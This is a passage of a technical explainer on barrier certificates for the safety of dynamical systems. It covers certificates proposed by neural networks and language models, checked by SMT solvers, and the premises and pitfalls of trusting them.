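# Can a safety certificate be trusted when an untrusted learned system wrote it and a sound verifier checked it?

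## What is a safety certificate, and how does a learned system come to propose one?

A safety certificate is a mathematical function whose properties prove that a system never reaches an unsafe state. Control engineers want such proofs for self-driving cars, drones, robot arms and implanted medical devices because simulation can test only finitely many of the infinitely many possible starting states. One common kind is the barrier certificate, which Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced in 2004. It builds on the work of the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who in the 1890s studied stability using energy-like functions that decrease as a system moves.

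Finding a safety certificate is the hard part. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety is undecidable even for some systems with very simple dynamics, meaning that no algorithm can settle the question in every case. It adds that practitioners have passed on much of the skill of finding certificates informally. Neural networks, and more recently language models, have taken over part of this search. Such a learned system, the generator, proposes a function that may well be wrong. The function is only a candidate until a separate program, the checker, accepts or rejects it.

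### The three conditions

A dynamical system is a rule for how a state changes over time. The state x is a list of n real numbers, such as positions and speeds, and X is the set of all states considered. In continuous time, the rule is x′(t) = f(x(t)), where the vector field f gives the direction and speed of the system's motion at each state. In discrete time, the rule is x[k+1] = f(x[k]), where f gives the next state. A trajectory is a path that follows the rule. The system is safe if no trajectory that starts in the initial set X_I ever enters the unsafe set X_U, where X_I and X_U are subsets of X.

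A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns one number to each state and meets three conditions. Taheri and colleagues state them as follows:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X_I.
2. B(x) > 0 for every x in X_U.
3. In continuous time, ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0 for every x in X with B(x) = 0. In discrete time, B(f(x)) − B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X.

The expression ∇B(x)·f(x) is the Lie derivative of B, the rate at which B changes as the system moves through x. It equals the sum over all coordinates i of ∂B/∂xᵢ times fᵢ(x).

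These conditions imply safety because they rule out any trajectory from X_I to X_U. In continuous time, if a trajectory started in X_I and reached X_U at time T, B would be at most zero at the start and positive at T. Because B varies continuously, there would be a last moment before T at which B was zero, and B would be positive from then until T. Its rate of change at that moment could not be negative. But the third condition requires a negative rate at every state where B is zero, so the trajectory cannot exist. In discrete time, B starts at or below zero and never rises from one step to the next, so the system never reaches X_U, where B is positive. Here the third condition has to cover all of X and not only the boundary B = 0, because a jump can carry the system across the boundary without landing on it.

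In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) calls the requirements that such a function must meet a "proof rule". Every proof rule rests on a theorem of the same form, that if a function with the required properties exists, the system behaves as specified. Different rules cover different behaviour. For example, one can prove that a computer program halts by finding a quantity that decreases at every step and has a finite minimum. For a given system and candidate function, each condition in the rule becomes a concrete statement to prove, called an obligation.

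The obligations are inequalities about individual states, so checking them doesn't require reasoning about trajectories, even though safety is a claim about all motions over unlimited time.

### An example by hand

Taheri and colleagues include a four-dimensional system that is small enough to check on paper:

x₁′ = −x₁ + 4.5
x₂′ = x₁ − x₂ − 3
x₃′ = −0.5·x₃
x₄′ = −0.3·x₄

Initially x₁ lies between 1.75 and 2.25, and the other three coordinates lie between −0.1 and 0.1. (Taheri and colleagues print only three intervals for the four coordinates; repeating the last one is the natural way to complete the list.) In the unsafe set x₁ and x₂ both lie between 9 and 10, while x₃ and x₄ may take any value between −5 and 5. Their language-model framework produced this candidate:

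B(x) = (x₁ − 4.5)² + (x₂ − 1.5)² + x₃² + x₄² − 25

The four squares add up to the squared distance from (4.5, 1.5, 0, 0), so the states with B ≤ 0 form a ball of radius 5 around that point. The point is also the system's only equilibrium, the state where all four rates of change are zero.

For the first obligation, B is largest at the initial state farthest from the centre, which has x₁ = 1.75, x₂ = −0.1, and x₃ and x₄ at either end of their intervals. The squares there are 7.5625, 2.56, 0.01 and 0.01, so B is at most −14.8575 on the initial set. For the second obligation, the unsafe state nearest the centre is (9, 9, 0, 0). The squares there are 20.25, 56.25, 0 and 0, so B is at least 51.5 on the unsafe set.

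The third obligation takes a little algebra. Write y₁ = x₁ − 4.5 and y₂ = x₂ − 1.5 for the displacements from the equilibrium. The first two equations become y₁′ = −y₁ and y₂′ = y₁ − y₂, and the Lie derivative of B is

−2y₁² + 2y₁y₂ − 2y₂² − x₃² − 0.6·x₄² = −y₁² − y₂² − (y₁ − y₂)² − x₃² − 0.6·x₄².

Every term on the right is zero or negative. On the boundary B = 0, the squares y₁², y₂², x₃² and x₄² add up to 25, so the expression is at most −0.6 × 25 = −15. B therefore falls at a rate of at least 15 wherever a trajectory meets the boundary. All three obligations hold, so the system is safe.

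Any constant from 10.1425 up to, but not including, 76.5 would have worked in place of 25, and this freedom is one reason guessing certificates is feasible. Some certificates have less room. In a discrete-time system from the same benchmark, each step shrinks the distance to the origin by a factor of 100, so the third condition holds easily for B = x₁² + x₂² − 0.5. But the initial and unsafe sets nearly touch. B is at most −0.0375 on the initial set and at least 0.0625 on the unsafe set, so a slightly different constant would have failed.

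Many systems also take a control input, such as a steering command. For these, the generator has to propose both B and a controller, which is a formula for the input in terms of the state. Of the 100 systems in BarrierBench, 68 take a control input. One of them contains the term −0.95·sin(x₁), as a pendulum's equation does. The controller that the framework found adds 0.8·sin(x₁) to the same equation, which cancels most of the sine, and strongly damps all four coordinates. Once the controller is substituted into the system, it is part of f, so the three conditions apply unchanged.

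### Searching for a violation

Rearranging terms into squares worked above because the example is easy. A checker needs a more general method, and it cannot test states one by one because the claim covers a continuum of them. The usual approach is to negate the claim and search for a single state that violates the condition. If no such state exists, the condition holds everywhere. Any violating state the checker finds is a counterexample that shows where the candidate fails.

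Suppose a generator had proposed B(x) = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² − 16 for the four-dimensional system, a ball of radius 4 around the origin. The first two obligations hold, since B is below −10 on the initial set and above 140 on the unsafe set. The third fails at the state (4, 0, 0, 0), where B is zero and its gradient is (8, 0, 0, 0). The first coordinate is growing there at a rate of 0.5, so the Lie derivative is +4. Trajectories leave this ball because they all head for an equilibrium outside it, but they never reach the unsafe set. A counterexample refutes the candidate without settling whether the system is safe.

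Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, join the negated conditions into one query. For the strict form of the third condition, the query asks for a state x in X such that

(x ∈ X_I and B(x) > 0) or (x ∈ X_U and B(x) ≤ 0) or (B(x) = 0 and ∇B(x)·f(x) ≥ 0).

(They state the third condition with ≤ 0 instead of < 0, so their own query has > 0 in the last part. The argument for safety given above needs the strict version.)

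SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers are programs that handle such queries. A plain satisfiability solver takes a formula of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", and looks for an assignment that makes the whole formula true. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic over numbers. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) gives a small example with the function g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3·tanh(1 − x) + 3/2, where tanh is an S-shaped curve common in neural networks. When asked whether g is negative for any x ≥ 0, the solver returns "unsat", meaning that no such x exists. This can be confirmed by hand, since g(0) is about 0.18 and g only increases from there. Outside the permitted range, at x = −0.2, g is slightly below zero. The function is in effect a tiny neural network, and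 the same technique carries over to larger ones.

The opposite answer, sat, means that a solution exists, and the solver supplies it. Some solvers can also return δ-sat, which means that a slightly weakened version of the query has a solution, where the user sets the permitted slack δ. The original query is then still undecided. The solver dReal works this way, which lets it handle sines and exponentials. Z3, another widely used solver, gives exact answers on polynomial formulas, but Peruffo and colleagues could not use it on other kinds. Any solver may also run out of time.

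A checker is sound if it never accepts a false obligation. For an SMT solver, this means never returning unsat when a solution exists. A checker is complete if it always reaches a verdict and accepts every true obligation. Soundness is the property that matters for safety, because an unsound checker can certify a dangerous system, while an incomplete one wastes effort and leaves good candidates unused.

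### The loop, and the networks inside it

Counterexamples also improve the next proposal. In counterexample-guided synthesis, the generator proposes a candidate, the checker searches for a violation, and any violating state goes back to the generator for another attempt. The loop ends when the checker finds no violation or time runs out. Peruffo and colleagues stress that the generator need not be sound, because a candidate becomes a certificate only after the checker's solver returns unsat. They do not claim completeness, so the loop may run forever even on a safe system.

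Peruffo and colleagues' generator is a neural network that takes the state x and returns the number B(x). Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a score for how badly B does on a finite sample of states. Two parts of the loss penalise wrong signs of B on sampled initial and unsafe states. The third condition applies where B = 0, but a randomly chosen state almost never lies exactly on that boundary, so they used a belt of states around it. At first they penalised states in the belt where the Lie derivative had the wrong sign. Training then sometimes produced candidates with no sampled states in the belt, which lowered the loss without improving the certificate. They changed this part of the loss to reward states in the belt where the derivative had the right sign.

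The checker's limits also affected the design of the networks. Most use polynomial activation functions, which make B a low-degree polynomial that solvers can process quickly. Because a single counterexample carries little information, the program scatters points around it, moves each one in the direction that makes the violation worse, and adds them to the training sample.

On eight test systems with two to eight dimensions, the loop started from 500 or 1,000 sampled states and needed at most eight rounds. Checking took under two seconds in total for six of the systems, and 75 seconds for the eight-dimensional one. Peruffo and colleagues also ran SOSTOOLS, an established package that searches for polynomial certificates by numerical optimisation. It produced candidates for five of the eight systems. Z3 confirmed one, refuted another and timed out on the other three. The refuted candidate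 shows that certificates from an established numerical method also need checking. The timeouts may reflect the candidates' awkward coefficients more than any error in them.

Abate and co-workers implemented the neural approach in a software tool called Fossil. Edwards and colleagues extended Fossil to train the controller and certificate together and to cover more goals, such as reaching a target region while avoiding an unsafe one.

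A more recent design does not alternate between training and checking. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) compute the loss on whole sets of states instead of samples. For the unsafe set, their method calculates a range guaranteed to contain every value the network takes there, and penalises the network until the lower end of that range is above zero. It treats the initial set and the boundary B = 0 in a similar way. When the total loss reaches zero, all three conditions hold, so there is no separate check. The network still does not have to be trusted, but the code that computes the ranges does, because it replaces the checker.

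### Language models as generators

A language model writes the certificate as a formula, just as it writes other text. It can be trained to do this, but training requires many systems with known certificates, and no such collection existed. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, made one by drawing random polynomials as certificates and constructing a system to fit each. For a polynomial B, the system is f = −∇B + S∇B, where S is a skew-symmetric matrix (its transpose is −S). The second term moves the state along the level sets of B without changing B's value, so the Lie derivative is −‖∇B‖², which is never positive. They place the initial set around the lowest point of B and the unsafe set around high points on the edge of the domain. They then produce further examples by rescaling, reflecting and shifting the coordinates.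 Systems built this way may well be tidier than those an engineer meets.

Ren and Zhao's checker also shows why checking a certificate can be much easier than finding one. It uses sum-of-squares methods, which prove that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, much as in the hand calculation above. Their third condition multiplies B by an auxiliary polynomial. When both are unknown, the search is computationally intractable in general. Once the language model supplies B, only the auxiliary polynomials are unknown, and the problem becomes convex, so standard optimisers can solve it efficiently.

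The other route uses a general-purpose model without further training. In Taheri and colleagues' framework, one component retrieves a similar system with a known certificate and gives it to the model as an example. The model then proposes B, along with a controller if the system needs one. A quick test on 5,000 sampled states rejects obvious failures, and SMT solvers check the rest. After a failure, the framework gives the model a list of which conditions failed and where. The model first adjusts coefficients and later changes the form of the expression. The framework allows five fresh starts with up to four refinements each, for a maximum of 25 proposals per system.

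Taheri and colleagues published their results in 2025, using models that newer ones have since replaced. In October 2026, Cao, Song and colleagues reported on a similar loop in *LLM2Cert*, using a newer model and a different benchmark of 105 systems. Their loop adds a proof assistant for obligations that SMT solvers cannot settle.

| Work | Language model | Solved with one proposal | Solved in the full loop |
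|---|---|---|---|
| Taheri and colleagues | GPT-4o | 17 of 100 | 46 of 100 |
| Taheri and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 63 of 105 | 81 of 105 |

With Claude Sonnet 4, the full framework solved 49 systems at the first attempt, against 41 for the bare prompt, so the looked-up example seems to have helped somewhat. The framework's other 41 successes came after feedback or a fresh start. Some of that gain must come from having more tries, and the comparison does not separate this from the effect of feedback. The ten systems the framework did not solve mostly mix trigonometric and exponential terms. On some, the model found no valid function, and on others, the solvers could not finish checking the one it proposed.

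The last row of the table is not directly comparable with the other two. Only 54 of Cao and colleagues' systems concern safety, while the rest concern stability and related properties. Their loop solved 45 of the 54. They also added high-dimensional systems, and they count a system as solved only if every obligation holds exactly as stated, whereas Taheri and colleagues' checker could replace difficult terms with approximations. The closest to a direct comparison is on the ten systems that BarrierBench had left unsolved, of which Cao and colleagues verified eight.

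## Why could a certificate be trusted when its author is not?

Nothing in the way a generator works vouches for the functions it proposes, so trust in an accepted certificate has to rest on something other than its author. It rests on five premises:

1. The proof rule is valid. If a function meets the stated conditions, the mathematical system it refers to is safe.
2. The checker is sound on this query. If it accepts these particular obligations, they are true.
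3. The encoding is faithful. The formulas in the checker's input state the intended obligations, about the intended dynamics, sets and controller.
4. The model covers the real system. Every motion that the real system can make is also a motion of the model.
5. The running system matches the model. Its controller and software are the ones that the engineers modelled.

Premises 2 and 3 together establish that B meets the conditions. Premise 1 turns that into the safety of the model, and premises 4 and 5 carry the result over to the machine. None of the five mentions the generator. B could come from a network, a textbook or a random number generator, and the argument would go through unchanged. (The generator can affect how likely premise 2 is to hold, since one that submits thousands of candidates may hit on one that slips through a bug.)

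The argument needs all five. Suppose a cart rolls towards a wall at one metre per second, so x′ = 1. It starts at or below x = −1, and the wall occupies x ≥ 1. The cart is certain to hit the wall, yet the failure of any single premise can lead to an accepted certificate:

- Invalid proof rule: suppose the rule asks only that the Lie derivative be at most zero where B = 0. Then B(x) = x³ qualifies. It is negative at the start and positive at the wall, and its Lie derivative, 3x², is zero at x = 0, the only place where B = 0.
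- Unsound checker: B(x) = x fails the third condition, because its Lie derivative is 1. A checker with a bug accepts it anyway.
- Unfaithful encoding: someone types x′ = −1 into the checker's input. The Lie derivative of B(x) = x is now −1, and a flawless checker accepts it.
- Wrong model: someone misjudges the slope and believes that the cart rolls backwards, so the model itself is x′ = −1. The encoding copies the model exactly, and B(x) = x passes again.
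- Mismatched deployment: the model includes a motor that pushes the cart back, x′ = 1 + u with u = −2. The certificate is right about that system, but the cart leaves the factory with software that sets u = 0.

The trusted base is everything that has to be correct for the five premises to hold, and the generator is not part of it. For a typical barrier certificate, it includes the theorem behind the proof rule, the solver, the program that writes the solver's input, the equations and measured parameters of the model, and the tools that install the controller. It also includes the compilers and processors that this software depends on.

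### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists worked out this division of labour long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula considered a computer that must decide whether to run a program from a stranger. A cryptographic signature would show who wrote the program, but trustworthy people also make mistakes. In Necula's scheme, the recipient publishes a safety policy, a formal statement of which operations a program may perform and under what conditions. The sender attaches a proof that the program complies. The recipient uses the program and the policy to compute a formula, called the verification condition, that is true only if the program complies. The recipient then checks that the attached proof proves this formula.

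The recipient computes the formula itself, so if someone tampers with the program, the formula changes and the proof normally no longer fits. Occasionally the proof still fits, but then the altered program is also safe, because the proof is valid for its new formula. The recipient therefore has to trust only the policy and a short validation program. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a later system in which the logic, the safety policy and the checker total fewer than 2,700 lines of code.

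In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee had already tried the scheme on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic inside an operating system's kernel. Their filters ran ten times faster than equivalents written for an interpreter that checked every memory access, because the proof made run-time checks unnecessary.

Necula's sender also has to supply loop invariants, statements that remain true each time a program repeats a loop. In his main example, a program that adds up the numbers in a list, the invariant is that one register always points to a valid list and another always holds an integer. A barrier certificate provides an invariant for a physical system, because B ≤ 0 is true at the start and stays true. Necula considered finding strong enough invariants very difficult in general and the main thing that makes certification hard, and learned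 generators now do this work.

Mathematicians had faced the problem of trusting a computer's result even earlier. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, trace it to Automath, a system that the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn conceived in 1968. Programs often contain bugs, so one might doubt a program's report that a proof is correct. In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk explain de Bruijn's answer, which was that a checking program only has to confirm that each step follows one of a small number of logical rules. The proof may run to several megabytes, while the program stays short enough for a person to inspect. A proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, meets the de Bruijn criterion if a small independent program can recheck its proofs. Barendregt (2007) argues in *Proofs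 of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry* that if tools check other tools, the last one has to be simple or the chain of checking never ends.

*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares this with a rival design that discards proofs to save memory and lets only a small kernel of code create theorems. A sceptic has to trust the kernel, because there is no stored proof to recheck. An SMT solver that answers only "unsat" offers less than either design, because it is a large program without a small kernel and leaves nothing to recheck unless it also writes a proof log.

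The same idea appears in everyday algorithms. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that takes an input x and returns an output y together with a witness w, which a checker can use to confirm that y is correct for x. Its first example is the problem of deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured red and green so that every link joins a red point to a green one. The witness is the colouring if one exists, and otherwise a closed loop with an odd number of links, around which the colours cannot alternate. The user doesn't need to know that every uncolourable network contains such a loop, or how the program found this one.

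Checkers of this kind can be much shorter than the programs they check. In LEDA, a library of algorithms, the module that pairs up as many points of a network as possible has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. The module that tests whether one can draw a network without crossing links has 900 lines, and its checker has 130.

### When checking is hard too

In general, we can expect checking to be easier than finding. An algorithm can always decide whether a given text is a formal proof of a given statement, as Barendregt and Wiedijk point out, even though no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary mathematical statement has a proof.

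Whether barrier certificates inherit this advantage depends on how much of the proof the generator supplies. McConnell and colleagues require that a witness be easy to check and that it be easy to understand why a valid witness makes the answer correct. A complete record of a program's run would meet only the first requirement, since one would still have to prove the program correct to learn anything from the record. A barrier certificate is easy to understand, since the argument from its three conditions to safety takes a paragraph, but the conditions can be very hard to check because B is not a complete proof. Necula's sender supplies both invariants and a proof that they work. The generator of a barrier certificate usually supplies only the counterpart of the invariants, so the checker must determine whether the obligations hold at infinitely many states.

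*Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2013) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether every trajectory that starts in the unit ball stays there, even when f is a polynomial of degree three. NP-hard means that a method that solved every instance quickly could also be used to solve a large family of other difficult problems quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

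Their construction leads directly to a barrier certificate that is hard to check. Let V be a polynomial in which every term has degree four, and let the system be x′ = −∇V(x). Take the unit ball as the candidate, B(x) = ‖x‖² − 1, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. For such a V, Euler's identity gives x·∇V(x) = 4V(x), so the Lie derivative of B is

−2x·∇V(x) = −8V(x).

The third obligation then holds exactly when V is positive at every point of the unit sphere. Ahmadi and Parrilo show that this question can encode a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each requiring that exactly one of three statements be true. They turn the clause "exactly one of x₁, not-x₂ and x₄" into the term (x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₄ − 1)², which is zero when the clause holds. For each variable they add xᵢ²(1 − xᵢ)², which is zero only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. The total reaches zero somewhere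 if and only if the puzzle has a solution, and an extra variable then brings every term to degree four without changing this. A checker that could always decide the third obligation quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, even though B is given and about as simple as a certificate can be.

This result concerns the worst case. Ahmadi and Parrilo note that it implies hard instances only as the number of variables grows, and has few implications for systems of moderate size. Peruffo and colleagues' solvers handled most of their systems quickly. The result still rules out a checker that is sound, always reaches a verdict and is always fast, unless those puzzles turn out to be easy.

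One option is to check a condition that is easier than the obligation itself, as Ren and Zhao do when they look for a sum of squares. But some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. Ahmadi and Parrilo give a system that has a valid polynomial proof of stability, but the sum-of-squares method finds none of the same degree. Another option is for the generator to supply exact sums of squares along with B. The checker then only has to multiply them out and compare coefficients, which restores most of the advantage that Necula's recipient has.

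### What has to match the real system

Premises 3 to 5 require the mathematical model to match the real machine. The vector field f must describe how the machine moves. The initial set must contain every state in which someone might switch the machine on, and the unsafe set must contain every harmful state. If the machine has a controller, the controller in the formula must be the one that runs.

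Once a machine has checked a proof, Paulson's most important remaining worry is whether the definitions and theorems are stated correctly, because "if they are wrong, the proofs mean nothing." The worry is milder in pure mathematics, where the definitions usually exist already, but serious for real-world problems, because a formal definition never fits the world exactly. He complains in particular about computer security, where he has often seen researchers formalise a protocol in a dubious way that favours the result they want.

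The checker needs a copy of the problem that the generator can't change. McConnell and colleagues warn that a program may tamper with its own input. A sorting program, for example, could erase its input and return an empty list, which is in order. The checker should therefore keep a private copy of the original list and confirm that the output contains the same items. For a safety certificate, the input is the description of the system and its sets. If a language model writes that description as well as B, it may leave out part of the unsafe set by mistake, and the checker will correctly accept a certificate for an easier problem. We would then have to trust the model to describe the problem correctly. A generator may still propose the controller, as in BarrierBench, provided that the checker's formula and the machine both use exactly that controller.

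This match is harder to secure for neural controllers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that verifiers usually examine a translation of the trained network into an exchange format, not the network itself. Many proofs also assume exact real numbers, while the running network rounds its arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) gives the example of a car whose network sets its acceleration from the distance and relative speed of the car in front. The network works with numbers scaled to between −1 and 1. A safety proof must therefore show that the network has some property on the scaled numbers, that the property survives conversion to and from physical units, and that any controller with the resulting property keeps the cars apart. A mistake in the scaling code would invalidate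 the conclusion even if the proof about the network were correct.

B is different because, when it serves only as a proof, it doesn't describe any part of the machine. Many constants would have worked in the four-dimensional example, and all of them prove the same fact about the same system. An engineer may therefore round a trained network's weights, or replace the network with a simpler polynomial, and check the result. If the checker accepts the result and the five premises hold, the system is safe, however much the result differs from what the generator produced.

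This freedom disappears if B also runs inside the machine. Abate describes control certificates, which establish that a safe command exists at every relevant state without specifying which one. At run time, a program chooses a command by solving a small optimisation problem involving B. Engineers often build this into a safety filter, which overrides the ordinary controller only when its command would violate the condition on B. A monitor just raises an alarm when the value of B gets too close to zero. In both cases, the running code has to compute the function that the checker accepted, to within the error the proof allows. A filter also needs the slope of B, or its value at the next state, to check each command.

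In the discrete-time example with B = x₁² + x₂² − 0.5, B is 0.0625 at the nearest unsafe state. If a monitor's copy of B returned values 0.07 too low, the result there would be −0.0075, and the monitor would treat that state as safe. If the shifted function had instead been submitted as a candidate, the checker would have rejected it, so the error would have done no harm.

### Valid, invalid and undecided

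A checker can show that a candidate is valid, show that it is invalid, or leave it undecided. It leaves the candidate undecided when it times out, returns δ-sat, or finds no sum-of-squares decomposition.

Tools and their users sometimes label both of the last two outcomes "failed", although they call for different responses. A violating state is easy to confirm by substituting it into the formula, and the generator can learn from it. An undecided candidate may be valid, and it may make sense to give the solver more time or to rewrite the same function in a form the solver handles better. Neither outcome shows that the system is unsafe. Certifying algorithms have the same limitation. McConnell and colleagues observe that when a checker rejects a witness, the answer may be wrong or only the witness may be, and the user discards the answer either way.

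Rejecting a good candidate only makes the checker less useful, since the engineers can try another candidate or another solver. Accepting a bad one compromises safety, because the search stops and nothing later in the loop checks that candidate again. A checker that never reached a verdict would be sound but useless, so the practical aim is to reach a verdict on as many candidates as possible without ever accepting a bad one.

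Success rates are easier to interpret when they report separately how many candidates were verified, were refuted, or timed out. In Peruffo and colleagues' comparison, Z3 refuted only one of the SOSTOOLS candidates and timed out on three others. Counting those timeouts as failures would attribute errors to SOSTOOLS that nobody has shown it made.

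## Do the certificate's conditions really imply safety?

A checker confirms that the certificate satisfies a set of inequalities, but only the proof rule connects those inequalities to the claim that the system stays safe. If the rule is wrong, a sound checker can confirm every inequality for an unsafe system.

*Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) starts from the property that a barrier certificate should establish, which is that B is at most zero at every reachable state and positive at every unsafe state. In general, nobody can check this directly, because they would need to know which states are reachable. A proof rule replaces it with a stronger condition that a checker can test one state at a time, such as a limit on the Lie derivative. Researchers want that condition to be as weak as possible, since a weaker one admits more functions for the generator to find. But every weakening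 needs a new theorem, because each kind of certificate requires its own proof that it implies safety, as *Verification of Quantum Systems using Barrier Certificates* (2023) points out. The implication runs only one way, so a safe system may have no certificate of a given kind.

### A derivative of zero on the boundary

If the rule requires the Lie derivative to be at most zero only where B = 0, an unsafe system can meet the certificate's conditions. In the earlier example of a cart that rolls towards a wall with x′ = 1, B(x) = x³ meets them when the initial set is [−1, −0.5] and the unsafe set is [1, 2]. For the third obligation, the solver searches for a state with x³ = 0 and 3x² > 0, and correctly returns unsat because none exists. But a cart that starts at −0.5 hits the wall 1.5 seconds later.

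At x = 0 the gradient of x³ is zero, so the Lie derivative is zero whatever f is. The obligation therefore holds however fast the cart is moving, so it doesn't constrain the motion at the one place where it was supposed to stop the cart.

The strict rule requires 3x² < 0 at x = 0 and so rejects the candidate. A strict inequality also guarantees a non-zero gradient on the boundary, because a zero gradient would make the Lie derivative zero. Cao and colleagues require both the strict inequality and a non-zero gradient, which is redundant but harmless. The query that Peruffo and colleagues print uses the weaker inequality, so a sound solver would return unsat for x³. This probably did not affect their results, because the query could wrongly accept a trained function only if its derivative were exactly zero somewhere on its boundary.

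Another way to repair the rule is to require that B never increase anywhere in X. The function x³ violates this requirement at every state except 0. *Verification of Quantum Systems using Barrier Certificates* calls such certificates convex because any weighted average of two of them is another such certificate, which is convenient for an optimiser. But this requirement also excludes functions that rise harmlessly far from the boundary.

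Another repair limits how fast B may rise. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) quotes a rule of this kind for systems with a control input. In the sign convention used here, it requires the rate of change of B to be at most α(−B), where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may then rise while it is well below zero, but it has to fall wherever it is positive. The rule works only if it also holds just beyond the boundary. If an engineer checked it only where B ≤ 0, x³ would pass again with α(s) = 3s^(2/3), because α(−B) would equal 3x², which is exactly the rate at which B rises.

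### Leaving the checked domain

Engineers often choose a bounded X, and the solver dReal requires finite bounds on every variable. The strict rule then has its own gap, because the third condition doesn't apply to states outside X.

Let the state be a point (x, y) that moves according to x′ = −y and y′ = x. Every trajectory is an anticlockwise circle around the origin. The initial set is a disc of radius 0.04 around (−1, 0.1), and the unsafe set is a disc of radius 0.1 around (1, 0.3). The domain X is the half-plane y ≥ 0.05, which contains both discs. Take B(x, y) = x as the candidate:

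- On the initial set, B is at most −0.96.
- On the unsafe set, B is at least 0.9.
- The Lie derivative of B is −y, which is at most −0.05 throughout the domain, and in particular where B = 0.

All three obligations hold, the third one strictly. But a trajectory from (−1, 0.1) moves down and leaves the domain after about 0.05 time units. It follows the lower half of its circle and crosses x = 0 near (0, −1.005), where B is rising at a rate of about 1. It then re-enters the domain on the right and enters the unsafe disc about 3.4 time units after the start. Every other trajectory from the initial set does the same, because their circles have radii between 0.96 and 1.05 and the unsafe disc covers all distances from the origin between 0.95 and 1.14.

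The usual proof uses the last moment before the collision at which B was zero, and relies on B falling at that moment. Here the state at that moment lies outside X, where the verifier checked nothing.

The missing premise is that trajectories stay in X until they reach the unsafe set. Cao and colleagues include this premise in their definition of safety, which rules out only trajectories that reach the unsafe set without first leaving X. By that definition the rotating point is safe, and B = x is a valid certificate for it. The theorem is correct, but it proves a weaker property than most readers would take "safe" to mean. Someone has to supply the premise before the certificate can rule out a collision.

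Sometimes physics keeps the system inside X, as when X excludes negative water levels in a tank. Another option, which Cao and colleagues also describe, is to declare everything outside X unsafe. B would then have to be positive outside X, and B = x fails this condition at (−1, −1). A third option is to require that the whole set B ≤ 0 lie inside X. In continuous time, it is enough for every state with B = 0 to lie in X, because B can't go from negative to positive without passing through zero. The example fails this condition too, because B = 0 on the line x = 0, and the part of that line below y = 0.05 lies outside X.

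X can also be the whole space, though this makes checking harder. Cao and colleagues do this for a two-dimensional system with a cosine in its dynamics. They could not use dReal, which handles cosines but not unbounded variables. Another solver, cvc5, could take the third obligation as input but timed out after 30 seconds. A language model then proved the obligation in the proof assistant Lean on its third attempt.

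### Networks with kinks

So far we have assumed that B has a gradient everywhere. Many learned certificates do not, because their networks use the ReLU activation function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Its slope is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z, but it has no slope at z = 0. A network of ReLUs is made up of linear pieces. Where these pieces meet, B generally has no gradient and therefore no Lie derivative.

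Training software assigns the ReLU a slope at z = 0, often 0, which makes its derivative a step function. This works well enough for training. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) object that some verification methods make the same assumption in their proofs, where it lacks rigour. Those methods rely on a theorem that trajectories never leave the set B ≤ 0 exactly when the Lie derivative is at most zero on the boundary. The theorem requires B to be continuously differentiable, meaning that its gradient exists everywhere and changes without jumps, and the gradient must be non-zero on the boundary. A ReLU network is not continuously differentiable at its creases. Assigning slopes there does not make the theorem apply, because the step function still jumps.

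That is an objection to the proof, and Ren and colleagues do not exhibit a false certificate that such a method has accepted. It is easy to construct a network that shows the danger, though. For the cart, take

B(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x + 5) + 5.

For every x ≥ −5, this network computes exactly B(x) = x, whose Lie derivative is 1, so the checker should reject it. But at x = 0, the only state where B = 0, the first two ReLUs are at their kinks. If the software assigns them a slope of 0, they contribute nothing and the third contributes −1, so the computed Lie derivative is −1. Even the strict condition then appears to hold, although the cart crosses x = 0.

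A checker that allows either slope for each ReLU at its kink would get values between −1 and 3 here and reject the network. The methods that Ren and colleagues criticise compute a range of possible Lie derivatives instead of a single value, so they may well avoid this problem in practice, but justifying them would still require a different theorem.

Kinks cause more trouble when the control input is free. Zhang and colleagues give an example with x₁′ = x₁ + u and x₂′ = −x₁ + 5x₂, where u may take any value. In the sign convention used here, their candidate is B = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1, which a network with four ReLUs can represent exactly. The set B ≤ 0 is a diamond with corners at distance 1 from the origin. On each edge, some input pushes the state back inside. The upper right edge needs a strongly negative u and the upper left edge a strongly positive one. No input satisfies both conditions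 at the top corner (0, 1), where these edges meet. The state escapes there because x₂ grows at a rate of 5 whatever u is. Every trajectory that starts in the diamond with x₂ above 1/5 eventually leaves it.

The states on the creases make up a vanishingly small part of the space, so a random sample would almost certainly contain none of them. A method that checks only where B has a gradient would also miss the problem.

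### Which directions stay inside

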